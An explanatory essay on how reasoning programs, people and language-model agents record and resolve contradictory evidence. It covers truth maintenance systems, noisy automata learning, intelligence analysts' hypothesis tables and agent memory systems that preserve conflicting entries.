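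Recording the conditions under which each claim holds can sometimes remove a conflict. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest that Ann may have just become head of the chair while her promotion was still going through, so a date on each entry would explain the contradiction. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model had plenty of information about the subject, but the answer depended on whether the claim was about Europeans, since Indigenous peoples and Norse explorers had arrived earlier.

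Recording the source of each statement can also let a system learn about that source from a contradiction. Panti describes a guessing game in which one player thinks of a number and may lie up to a fixed number of times when answering questions. If that player says "the number is 7" and later "the number is not 7", the other player knows that one lie has been used. If the limit was one lie, every later answer must be true. If the two statements had come from two players with one lie each, the listener would know that one of them had lied but not which, and could not fully trust either.

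Merging reports loses information about which ones included contrary evidence. Suppose one computer reports that a claim is "true" and a second reports "both" because its own sources disagree. If a server combines these reports into "both", the result no longer shows that the first computer found no contrary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* explains that a server needs 16 values to represent every combination of reports, and that another server receiving its reports would need 65,536. The extra values don't change which conclusions follow from which premises in the basic logic. For most purposes, it is easier to store each report with its source and calculate a summary when needed.

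To work out which assumption to give up, a program needs to record the assumptions each conclusion depended on, as well as the sources. Some programs also store the combinations of assumptions that have failed, called *nogoods*.

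## How do programs use stored contradictions to give up an assumption?

A *truth maintenance system* records the assumptions behind each conclusion a larger reasoning program draws. Jon Doyle built an influential early one in the late 1970s. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains how Doyle's system works and proposes an alternative.

### Recording reasons

Doyle's system stores each belief with a *justification*, a record of the other beliefs that support it. A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. For example, a program might believe a temperature sensor works as long as it has no reason to believe the sensor is faulty. Beliefs of this kind are the program's assumptions.

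Suppose a program assumes that its model of a building's heating is right and that the sensor works. The model predicts 20 degrees, but the sensor shows a different temperature. The system then takes four steps:

1. It traces the two conflicting conclusions back to the assumptions behind them.
2. It picks one assumption to give up, such as "the sensor works".
3. It adds a justification for believing that the sensor is faulty. This justification cites the other assumption, that the model is right.
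4. It withdraws the belief that the sensor works, and every conclusion that depended on it.

Because of step 3, the conclusion that the sensor is faulty depends on the model. If the program later gives up the model, that conclusion loses its support, and the program accepts the sensor's readings again. A program that had recorded only "the sensor is faulty" could not trace that conclusion back to the model.

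Doyle's system can work with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer objects that this makes it hard to compare two equally plausible explanations or return to an earlier one. It also wastes useful work, because when two assumptions contradict each other, a program should avoid conclusions that depend on both but can still explore what follows from each separately.

### Keeping several explanations open

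De Kleer's system gives each conclusion a *label* that lists the sets of assumptions from which it follows. In the table, M is the assumption that the heating model is right, and S1 and S2 are the assumptions that two sensors work.

| What happens | What the system records |
| --- | --- |
| The model predicts 20 degrees | "It is 20 degrees" follows from {M} |
| The first sensor shows a different temperature | "It is not 20 degrees" follows from {S1} |
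| These conclusions conflict | {M, S1} is a nogood |
| The second sensor agrees with the first | "It is not 20 degrees" also follows from {S2} |
| The conclusions conflict again | {M, S2} is a nogood |

Any set that contains a nogood is also contradictory. Accepting or leaving out each of the three assumptions gives eight possible sets, and the two nogoods rule out three of them. Of the remaining sets, only {M} and {S1, S2} can't take another assumption without becoming contradictory. Either the model is right and both sensors are faulty, or both sensors work and the model is wrong.

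The system keeps both possibilities open. Belnap's logic would give "it is 20 degrees" the value "both", but the labels also show what the program would have to give up to resolve the conflict.

When a new conclusion follows from two earlier ones, the system combines their labels. Suppose one conclusion follows from {A, B} or {B, C, D}, the other follows from {A, C} or {D, E}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. Merging one set from each label gives four combinations. The system drops {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is enough, and it drops {A, B, D, E} because that set contains the nogood. The new label contains the remaining two sets, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

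This record can save a lot of work. In one of de Kleer's examples, a program looks for values of three variables that satisfy two conditions, and each value requires a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations separately takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which undoes the most recent choice after each failure, takes 14. A program could avoid eight of those 14 by keeping earlier results and remembering which choices caused each failure.

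The idea came partly from programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts the voltages, and compares them with measurements. Each contradiction narrows the fault to a group of components. The best next measurement is the one that would reveal the most about the components still in doubt.

### One contradictory reading or two

Nogoods show which explanations remain possible, but not which one is most probable. Suppose the heating model is wrong with probability 0.02, each sensor is faulty with probability 0.05, and these events are all independent. For simplicity, suppose also that a reading always contradicts the prediction if the model is wrong or the sensor is faulty.

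| | After one contradictory reading | After two, from different sensors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right, sensor or sensors faulty | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0025 |
| Model wrong | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Resulting probability that the model is wrong | 29% | 89% |

After one contradictory reading, a faulty sensor is a better explanation than a wrong model, so it is reasonable to keep the model. After a second, a wrong model is about eight times as probable as two faulty sensors.

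A learner that settles each contradiction separately never reaches this conclusion. It compares 0.049 with 0.02, classifies the first sensor as faulty, and discards the contradiction. When the second sensor also contradicts the model, the learner makes the same comparison and classifies that sensor as faulty too. It would still keep the model after contradictory readings from ten sensors, although the chance of ten independent faults is about one in ten trillion.

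The learner needs to remember that a fault in the first sensor was only one of two possible explanations for the first reading. If it instead treats the fault as certain, the fault fully explains that reading, and the probability that the model is wrong returns to 0.02.

The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently. If both came from a bad batch and always failed together, the second reading would add nothing, and the comparison would still be 0.049 against 0.02.

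### When a record is unnecessary

An ideal Bayesian doesn't need to store the first reading, because its updated probabilities already include everything that reading showed about the model. After the first reading, it assigns 71% to "the model is right and the first sensor is faulty" and 29% to "the model is wrong". The second reading has a probability of 1 if the model is wrong, but only 0.05 if the model is right. Multiplying gives 0.29 for "the model is wrong" and about 0.036 for "the model is right", so the probability that the model is wrong rises to 89%, as before.

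This works because the reasoner keeps every explanation, with its probability, instead of choosing one. That can take too much memory, since thirty true-or-false assumptions give more than a billion combinations. Independence among the assumptions can make the calculation much smaller, but many programs still keep only the best few explanations. Stored contradictions let such a program recover an explanation it dropped too early.

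The record also helps if someone thinks of a new hypothesis later. Suppose both sensors showed 68, and someone now suggests that they were set to Fahrenheit, since 68 degrees Fahrenheit is 20 degrees Celsius. If the chance of this setting was 1 in 1,000, the chance of the setting and these readings together is also 0.001, because the setting predicts both readings perfectly. If the model had a 0.02 chance of being wrong, and a wrong model could have led to any of a hundred readings with equal probability, the chance of a wrong model and this reading together is 0.02 ÷ 100, or 0.0002. The Fahrenheit hypothesis is therefore about five times as probable as a wrong model.

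A learner that had kept only "89% likely that the model is wrong" could not make this calculation, because it would no longer have the readings. Keeping only the nogoods would not be enough either, because the nogood {M, S1} was wrong. The program had also assumed, without recording it, that the sensor showed degrees Celsius.

Kocabas (1991), in *Conflict Resolution as Discovery in Particle Physics*, describes BR-3, a program that tests new hypotheses against stored data. Its data include particle reactions that physicists have observed and others that they have never observed, even though those reactions would conserve electric charge. In one unobserved reaction, a proton turns into two pions, which are lighter particles. BR-3 looks for an explanation as follows:

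1. It checks whether any conservation law it knows forbids the reaction, and finds none.
2. It proposes a new property, with a value of 1 for the proton and 0 for the pions. If reactions conserve this property, the proton can't decay into pions, because 1 does not equal 0 + 0.
3. It tests these values on the observed reactions. In one, two protons produce a proton, a neutron and a pion. The totals match only if the neutron also has a value of 1.
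4. If the values don't fit every observed reaction, it first tries other values for particles such as the neutron, then for the proton and pions.

In this way, BR-3 reproduced the discovery of several properties, including the one physicists call baryon number. Giving the proton a value of 1 was only one of several choices that would have explained the missing reaction, so the program needed the stored reactions to test it. However, BR-3 treats every reported observation as correct, so a single false report could make it reject the right values.

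### Rebuilding a model after conflicting observations

Programs in *automata learning* often have to deal with observations that may be wrong. An *automaton* is a model of a device with a limited number of states. Each input produces an output and may move the device to another state. A learning program sends sequences of inputs to a real device, such as a bank card, and tries to build an automaton that responds the same way.

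A long sequence can show that the automaton is wrong without showing where the mistake is. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) gives a short algorithm for finding it. The learner cuts the sequence in half and looks up the state that the first half should lead to. It reaches that state by a route it already knows and runs the second half from there. If the test shows that the two routes lead to different states, the mistake is in the first half. Otherwise, the learner searches the second half. Each test halves the part left to search, so finding a mistake among 1,000 inputs takes about ten tests.

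A program that models a device as a deterministic automaton assumes that the device always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) studies *conflicts*, in which the same inputs give different outputs because of noise or because the device has changed. No deterministic automaton can produce both results.

Earlier learners handle conflicts badly because they store observations only in the structure they use to build the model. If an observation turns out to be wrong, the learner has to rebuild the whole structure and repeat many tests. Engineers usually try to prevent this by running every test several times and using the most common result. A wrong result can still corrupt the model if there are too few repeats, and the learner runs out of time if there are too many.

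Ferreira and colleagues add a separate program, the *Reviser*, between the learner and the device. The Reviser stores observations in a tree, in which sequences that start with the same inputs share a branch. It works in four steps:

1. When the learner asks what a sequence produces, the Reviser looks for the answer in the tree and tests the device only if it has no answer.
2. If a new result conflicts with the tree, the Reviser updates the tree and tells the learner to remove the affected part of its model. The simplest way to do this is to restart the learner.
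3. The learner rebuilds its model from the tree without repeating those tests.
4. When the learner proposes a complete model, the Reviser checks it against the tree, then runs new tests to look for mistakes.

For example, suppose a device has two buttons and a light. Pressing A-A-A gives red-red-green, A-A-B gives red-red-red, and A-B gives red-green. Later, pressing A-A-A again gives red-green-green. The new result conflicts with the first two at the second press, so the Reviser can delete everything that followed that press in both. It keeps the third result because the second press there was B.

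This rule always uses the newest result, which suits a device that has changed. Another rule keeps all the results and gives the learner the most frequent one. That suits random noise better, because one wrong result can't replace many correct ones.

The researchers simulated noise on models of 36 real systems, including bank cards and security software, and tested four learning algorithms. Overall, the learners with a Reviser found the correct automaton in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the usual method. The table shows the results for one bank card when noise altered the inputs, with each method at its best settings.

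| Noise | Success without Reviser | Success with Reviser | Tests per successful run without Reviser | Tests per successful run with Reviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 100% | 100% | 18,800 | 23,668 |
| Middle | 91% | 100% | 106,432 | 25,818 |
| Highest | 20% | 100% | 53,484 | 57,116 |

(The paper gives the highest noise level both as a probability of 0.1 for each symbol and as 0.1%.)

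With little noise, the Reviser increased the number of tests on this card without improving the result. It more than doubled the number of tests on another bank card but reduced it on some security software. Its advantage appeared when there was enough noise that repeating the tests failed to catch some wrong results.

These experiments don't show that keeping both sides of a conflict helps, because the Reviser used the rule that deletes the older result. The learner also chose the model it had produced most often as its final answer, which helped filter out noise. The gain came from being able to undo a mistake with little work. Ferreira and colleagues left testing the rule that keeps every result, and testing on devices that really change, to future work.

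### Starting a new category

A learner can also respond to a mismatch by creating a new category and leaving the old one unchanged. This happens in Stephen Grossberg's *adaptive resonance theory*, which describes how brains and artificial networks could learn categories. Grossberg (1982), in *Processing of Expected and Unexpected Events During Conditioning and Attention*, argues that expected and unexpected events need different mechanisms. In his theory, an unexpected event resets short-term memory and starts a search that can produce a new category.

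Grossberg discusses an experiment in which a surprise affected learning only later. Rats first learned that a light predicted a shock. The researchers then presented the light and a tone together, followed by one shock for some rats and two for others. When they tested the tone alone, both groups feared it equally. Other rats had the same training plus one more trial with the light, the tone and a single shock. Among these, the rats that had earlier received the surprising second shock feared the tone more. The surprise had evidently left some trace that the first test did not reveal.

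In a version of the theory that Grossberg later developed with Gail Carpenter, a threshold called *vigilance* determines how large a mismatch the network accepts. In its simplest form, the network compares an input's features with those of its best-fitting category:

**match = features the input shares with the category ÷ features of the input**

If the match is at or above the threshold, the network accepts the input and keeps only the shared features in the category. If it is below, the network tries its other categories and creates a new one if none fits.

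Suppose a category formed from dogs has the features "four legs", "fur", "tail" and "barks". A cat has the first three but meows, so three of its four features fit the category and the match is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the network accepts the cat and removes "barks" from the category. Every later cat also has a match of 0.75. Even a thousand cats would not produce a separate category, because the network evaluates each mismatch on its own, like the learner that excuses one sensor at a time.

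With a threshold of 0.8, the first cat starts a new category. But a threshold of 1 is too strict, because a dog with one wrongly recorded feature would also start a new category. The network would end up with many categories that each cover only a few examples, and it would learn little about what those examples have in common. No single threshold can distinguish a recording error from the first example of something new, since both may differ from the category by the same amount.

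### Keeping the store small

A program that stores every contradiction also has to check new ideas against them. With 1,000 assumptions, de Kleer's system has about 10³⁰¹ possible sets to consider. The system can still be practical because contradictions usually come from a few assumptions, and a small nogood rules out every larger set that contains it. The system therefore stores only the smallest nogoods, so once it has {M, S1}, it can delete {M, S1, S2}.

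Deleting the larger nogoods loses nothing unless the smaller one turns out to be wrong. The system would then have to restore the larger ones and might have to recalculate every label. De Kleer recommends adding an extra assumption to any inference that the program might need to withdraw. In the heating example, this could be C, "the sensors show Celsius". The first nogood would then be {M, S1, C}, and the program could give up C without deleting anything. But this works only if the designer thinks of the assumption in advance.

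Automata learners have the same problem when their collections of observations grow. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) studies systems made of several interacting components. To keep searches fast, its learner cuts some observed sequences down to the shortest prefix that contains all the interactions in the full sequence.

Truth maintenance systems were also hard to use in practice. Paulokat (1992), in *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, a collection of workshop abstracts, notes that the theory was very promising but that connecting these systems to problem-solving programs caused many difficulties.

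### Nogoods in language-model agents

Some recent agents use nogoods to avoid repeating failed changes to themselves. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent without retraining its language model, by editing the agent's *skills* (mostly written instructions) and *tools* (programs the agent can run). The language model proposes several edits at once, and the system tests them together.

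If the edited agent fails a test, SkillSmith looks for the cause:

1. It runs the test on the old version. If that version also fails, the edits may not be to blame, so the system doesn't store a nogood.
2. If the old version passes, the system tries smaller groups of the edits to find a small group that still causes the failure.
3. It stores this group as a nogood, along with the versions of the skills and tools involved. It can add a repair later.

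Suppose a proposal changes a table-reading tool, a unit converter and a skill's instructions. If the test fails with both tool changes but passes when the system removes either one, the nogood contains those two changes. The system can still accept either change without the other.

For later proposals, SkillSmith gives the language model similar nogoods and any known repairs. It rejects a proposal that contains every edit in an active nogood, then lets the model revise it up to twice. It compares text edits by similarity of meaning instead of exact wording, so it could reject a good edit that resembles a bad one.

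A nogood expires when any skill or tool version recorded in it changes. An expired nogood can still help diagnose a failure, but it can't block a proposal. If the model proposes the same edits again, the system tests them and either renews the nogood or deletes it. Without this rule, an outdated nogood could last indefinitely because it would block the test that might show it was wrong, just as a bank that never lends to a group can't learn whether its members would repay.

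Wei and colleagues measured the effect of nogoods by removing them from the system. They used Qwen3.5-122B, an open language model.

| Measure | With nogoods | Without nogoods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on WildClawBench, a set of long tasks using several tools | 41.4% | 38.2% |
| Score on SealQA, questions with noisy or conflicting search results | 33.7% | 30.4% |
| Tasks on which the updated system did worse | 2.1% | 7.6% |

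The difference on SealQA is about three of its 92 test questions. The fall in the share of tasks that got worse is stronger evidence, and is also what we would expect from blocking edits that have already failed. But the comparison removed the search for causes, the stored failures, the repairs and the vetoes together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

Finding and storing the causes of failures also takes extra model calls. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about financial documents, SkillSmith used about 51 calls per round, compared with 43 for EvoSkill, a method that edits only skills. But SkillSmith needed fewer rounds, so it used 13% fewer calls in total, and it scored 72.2% compared with EvoSkill's 63.9%. SkillSmith's other features also contributed to this result.

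SkillSmith's nogoods record edits that failed, whereas de Kleer's nogoods record sets of assumptions that can't all be true. An agent could stop repeating a failed edit and still be wrong about why the edit failed.

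## Does writing down contrary evidence help people?

In *The autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), Darwin says that for many years he followed a "golden rule" of immediately noting any fact, observation or thought that opposed his general results. He had found that such facts were "far more apt to escape from the memory than favourable ones". Thanks to this habit, he wrote, critics raised very few objections that he had not already noticed and tried to answer.

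Darwin's rule is a remedy for forgetting, and his account of it is a single self-report. The account also doesn't establish how the notes affected his opinions. People can use a list of objections to reconsider a theory or to prepare its defence. The participants in Edwards and Smith's experiment worked hardest on the arguments they disliked, mostly to defend their existing views. To find out whether a written record changes conclusions, researchers have to compare people who keep one with people who don't. Most experiments that do this come from intelligence analysis.

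### Heuer's table

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, set out a method for analysts at the CIA and elsewhere. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) starts from a common mistake. An analyst picks the answer that seems most likely, finds plenty of evidence that fits it, and stops, without noticing that most of this evidence fits the other answers too. Heuer recommends eight steps instead:

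1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and events that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item, and mark whether the item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove items that don't help to choose between the hypotheses, but keep them in a separate list.
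5. Rank the hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistent marks is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the winner.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

For step 4, Heuer gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness they have. In step 5, analysts largely disregard the marks for consistent evidence, because it is easy to list plenty of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis.

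The method became very popular. After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques like it.

### When counting goes wrong

Choosing a hypothesis by counting the evidence marked inconsistent with it can give the wrong answer, because the count treats weak and strong evidence alike. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether troops near a border are there for an exercise or an attack, and marks an item of evidence as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its probability under that hypothesis is below 50%.

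| Evidence | Probability if exercise | Probability if attack | Inconsistent with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field hospitals arrive with large supplies of blood | 3% | 60% | Exercise |
| The government announced an exercise last month | 80% | 40% | Attack |
| Soldiers still get weekend leave | 80% | 40% | Attack |

An exercise has one inconsistent mark and an attack has two, so the count favours an exercise. However, the hospital evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 for an attack, while the other two items each have a ratio of only 2 to 1 for an exercise. If the items are independent and the analyst starts at even odds, an attack is 5 times as probable as an exercise, or 83% likely. Giving the hospital evidence a double mark, which Heuer uses for very strong evidence in his own example, would only tie the two hypotheses.

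Disregarding consistent marks causes a different error. An item that is 90% probable under one hypothesis and 50% probable under another gets no inconsistent mark in either column, yet it favors the first hypothesis by 1.8 to 1. Five independent items like this would favor it by about 19 to 1 without changing the ranking. The method also has no step that accounts for how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived.

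Heuer calls the count a rough ranking and suggests that analysts sometimes write in each cell how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who did this and multiplied the numbers in each column would get the right answer in the example above. Under the British defence ministry's handbook, analysts assign scores based on the same probabilities but add the scores. Several good matches can then outweigh an observation that the hypothesis makes almost impossible.

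He also insists that the analyst, not the table, makes the decision. If analysts disagree with the result, he tells them they must have left something out and should add it. This is sensible when the table is incomplete, but an analyst who looks for missing items only after an unwelcome result can keep adding them until the table supports the original opinion.

### Trials with analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran the most direct test in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups. The organisation's trainers taught one group the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in a half-day session, and the researchers told that group to use it. The other group had no ACH training and could work in any way.

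Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The researchers could use these figures in Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent, to calculate that the man had a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% of being a Dengo, 15% of being a Bango and 8% of being an Acanda.

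| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Considered all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how informative the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier judgements | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

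The training made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Neither group did well compared with guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time. The population shares mattered because the evidence fitted the Acanda and the Conda about equally well, but there were six times as many Conda.

The analysts also showed little bias for the method to remove. Only four without ACH and one with it relied solely on evidence that fitted a hypothesis. Most in both groups added up the evidence for and against, including 19 of the 25 who had been trained to count only the inconsistent evidence.

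Afterwards, the analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The ACH group's probabilities were also slightly further from the correct ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

ACH did make analysts much better at judging how useful each fact had been. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the facts' real value, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But within the ACH group, people who rated the facts better were no more accurate about the tribes.

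### More evidence, and evidence that changes direction

Because the British analysts received all their facts at once, the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people give up a hypothesis they favoured early on. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested this with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, in four rounds of 15. The possible causes were a loading error, a spark from friction, or a device that a crew member had planted. The early evidence favoured the loading error and the planted device, and the later evidence counted against them more than against friction.

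After each round, participants divided 100 points among the causes. The ACH group rated each piece of evidence in a table as they read it, while the others filled in the same table at the end. If people weigh evidence fairly, their confidence in a cause after one round should not predict how strongly they think the next round's evidence supports it.

Earlier confidence did predict later ratings in both groups. Participants gave more weight to evidence for the causes they already believed in, but they rarely took evidence against a cause as evidence for it, or the reverse. By the researchers' ratings, this happened in only 14 of 984 cases. Among people who had never been analysts, ACH reduced the correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings from 0.77 to 0.19. Among former analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

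The result for non-analysts is the best sign that the method can reduce bias, but it compares only seven people with five. The researchers had not planned to study experience, and their test treated several ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Fairer ratings also did not clearly lead to different conclusions. By the last round, the ACH group gave friction an average of 32 points and the others gave it 29, and both groups still preferred the loading error.

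Cheikes and colleagues also checked whether it matters when people write their judgement down. Among the former analysts, ratings had a similar relationship with confidence whether they were recorded immediately or at the end. The researchers concluded that people probably judge evidence when they first see it. If so, writing a note immediately, as Darwin did, would preserve a first judgement without correcting it. But this comparison included only 12 people, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

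Later tests have been no more encouraging. Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received evidence. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), 191 law students read about a suspect and chose what to ask next. Students preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they had ACH training, so again there was no confirmation bias for the training to reduce. Only about a third of the trained group reported using the table.

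### Was it a fair test?

In defense of ACH, many participants did not really use it. Half a day is little time to learn eight steps, and only five of the 25 trained British analysts ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone. These experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of teaching people ACH than about ACH carried out exactly as Heuer describes. The effect of teaching matters more to an agency deciding whether to pay for the training. Following step 5 more strictly might not have helped, since it would have meant discarding useful evidence.

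The tasks are a better reason for doubt. In the tribe experiment, the analysts received a complete list of hypotheses, so they didn't need step 1, where a group might think of an explanation that one person would miss. The task also penalized ignoring the population shares, a known weakness of ACH. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, with unreliable sources and missing data, and that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on messier ones.

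That reply is only partly convincing. Heuer argues for a table mainly because people can't keep several hypotheses and many facts in mind at once, and this matters more when there are more facts. The USS Iowa experiment had five times as many pieces of evidence, and ACH did seem to make its participants, who had never been analysts, weigh new evidence more fairly. None of these experiments tested whether a table helps someone who returns to a question months later, which is closer to how Darwin used his notes.

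### Considering the opposite

Filling in a table makes people think about contrary evidence as well as record it. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied people thinking about contrary evidence without recording it. One of their two experiments concerned new evidence on social issues, like the 1979 death-penalty experiment that two of them had helped run. The other concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

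In the first, the instruction was to imagine how one would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. A supporter of the death penalty who dismisses a study because it compared only a few states would have to ask whether that flaw would have seemed serious had the study found that executions deter murder. The question keeps the quality of the study fixed and changes only the result, so any difference in the answer must come from the result. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. People who misjudge evidence usually think they are being fair already, so a request for fairness gives them nothing new to do. (The Think-in-Opposites prompt for language models applies a similar idea to choosing tests.)

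Later researchers tried the technique on *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep their judgements too close to a number they saw first. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, found in two studies that such a number affected people less if they first thought of reasons why it was wrong. The effects in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* were smaller. Among people who had seen a high score for a supplier, considering the opposite lowered the average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75 but did not significantly change the rating for service. The change in the cost rating was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction.

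These are extensions to a different bias, not repetitions of the 1984 experiments. It is also uncertain why the technique works. One explanation in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* is that people who consider two opposing possibilities settle on a view midway between them. This would make someone whose view was too extreme more accurate, but it would make someone who was rightly 95% confident less accurate.

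### Writing for one side

In experiments on retracted claims, people read a claim, learn that it was false, and often go on believing part of it. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) reviews earlier findings that people hold on to a retracted claim more strongly if they have written an explanation of why it might be true. Writing an explanation of why the opposite might be true weakens the claim's influence. So writing seems to strengthen whichever side people write about, and a notebook of favourable evidence could do harm.

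Siebert and Siebert then compared three remedies in an experiment with 251 people. Some wrote an explanation supporting an alternative to the retracted claim, some read counterarguments supplied by the researchers, and some learned about the tendency to keep believing retracted claims. All three remedies helped, with a very large effect for reading the supplied counterarguments and medium effects for the other two. Having good counterarguments therefore mattered more in this experiment than the effort of writing them, perhaps because many people could not think of strong ones themselves.

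None of these experiments compared a group asked to write down contrary evidence with a group asked only to think about the same evidence. Without that comparison, the main argument for recording it is that a note can remind its writer of an observation they would otherwise have forgotten.

A written list may also help people understand why they are uncertain. Uncertainty from a lack of knowledge may feel different from uncertainty caused by conflicting evidence, and people may be able to learn to notice the difference. This suggestion comes from introspection, not an experiment, and a feeling of conflict could be mistaken. People could check the feeling by guessing which kind of uncertainty they have before they count the evidence in their notes.

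## Does keeping conflicts visible help AI agents?

A language-model agent depends on its notes more than a person does, because at the start of a new session it has only what it learned in training and what its software puts in the prompt. Its long-term memory is usually a store of text outside the model. A conflict between two entries can fail to reach the prompt when a new entry overwrites an old one, when a summary keeps only one of two conflicting facts, or when a search retrieves only one side. The agent then cannot resolve the conflict, however well it reasons.

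### Where conflicts disappear

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, traced this loss among cooperating agents. They took 11 tasks in which agents review business documents and report any problems, then created 73 conflicts by changing numbers in some of the documents. For example, two files might give different revenue figures for the same company and year.

Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task with one agent working alone, with a lead agent that could delegate to workers, and with a lead agent that had to leave all the reading to workers, who each received a share of the documents. The table shows how often both conflicting numbers reached each stage.

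| | One agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agents read both numbers | 50% | 63% | 69% |
| The lead had both numbers | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| The final report contained both | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16% | 24% | 13% |

Teams with required delegation read the most but flagged the fewest conflicts. Their workers had read both conflicting numbers in 301 cases but reported both in only 106. A number that conflicts with another file looks normal on its own, so a worker who sees only one file has little reason to mention it.

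Single agents also missed conflicts. They had both numbers in half of the cases but flagged the conflict in only 16%. In cases where one worker had read both numbers, teams required to delegate flagged 34% of the conflicts, compared with 23% for single agents. In cases where the numbers were split between workers, the teams flagged 10% and single agents 19%.

Optional delegation worked best for all three models. The workers' reports can't explain this for the two GPT models, because each model's workers reported both numbers in only one of 146 cases. Required delegation also changed several things at once, since it divided the documents and stopped the lead from reading them.

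Memory software for personal assistants loses conflicts too. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put conflicting information into long series of conversations with invented users, then checked what four memory systems returned. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 92% of cases, Mem0 in 69%, A-mem in 47% and MemOS in 46%. The systems often kept the facts but lost the dates, circumstances or sources that showed how those facts conflicted.

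### Keeping every version

Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, describe a shared memory that doesn't overwrite anything. It works in four steps:

1. Agents add entries, which can be evidence, claims, retractions or decisions. A claim gives a value for some property of a subject, along with its source, time and confidence. Agents can't edit an entry once they have added it.
2. When two agents combine their memories, the result contains every entry from both, so the order in which they merge makes no difference.
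3. When an agent consults the memory, StateFuse leaves out retracted claims and groups the rest by subject and property. If a property can have only one value but the claims give several, it lists them in a *conflict set*. This is a conflict state like Belnap's "both", with the competing values and their sources attached.
4. A program called a resolver picks one value for the current task or leaves the conflict open. Its choice doesn't change the stored entries.

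If one agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March, a planner could work towards the earlier date to be safe while the memory still shows both.

An agent can retract one particular entry by its identifier, or retract every claim with the same content. Retracting by content lets the agent correct a claim without knowing the entry's identifier. In 13 test corrections, retraction by content worked every time, while retraction by identifier worked in 10.

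Retracting by content also cancels matching claims that arrive later. StateFuse has no operation for withdrawing a retraction, so if one was made by mistake, new observations of the true value would not affect the agent's answers. The observations would remain in the history, but the memory would suppress them as counterevidence.

Volkov and colleagues compared StateFuse with three simpler memories: a list of all recorded values, a raw log, and a memory that kept only the latest value. They used 282 questions about conflicting facts from an existing benchmark. Each memory led to the right answer 97.5% of the time. Keeping only the latest value did no harm here because it was usually the correct one.

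The researchers then had the resolver abstain whenever the conflict was close. With StateFuse, the plain list or the raw log, accuracy fell to 64.9%, while the share of confident wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%. The resolver gave up 92 correct answers to avoid one wrong one, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 92 times as much harm as a missing one.

Caution was more useful in a second test, with 50 artificial tasks in which agents could check facts before acting.

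| Memory and policy | Success before checking | Success after checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the latest value | 40% | 60% |
| Keep every value, always choose one | 60% | 80% |
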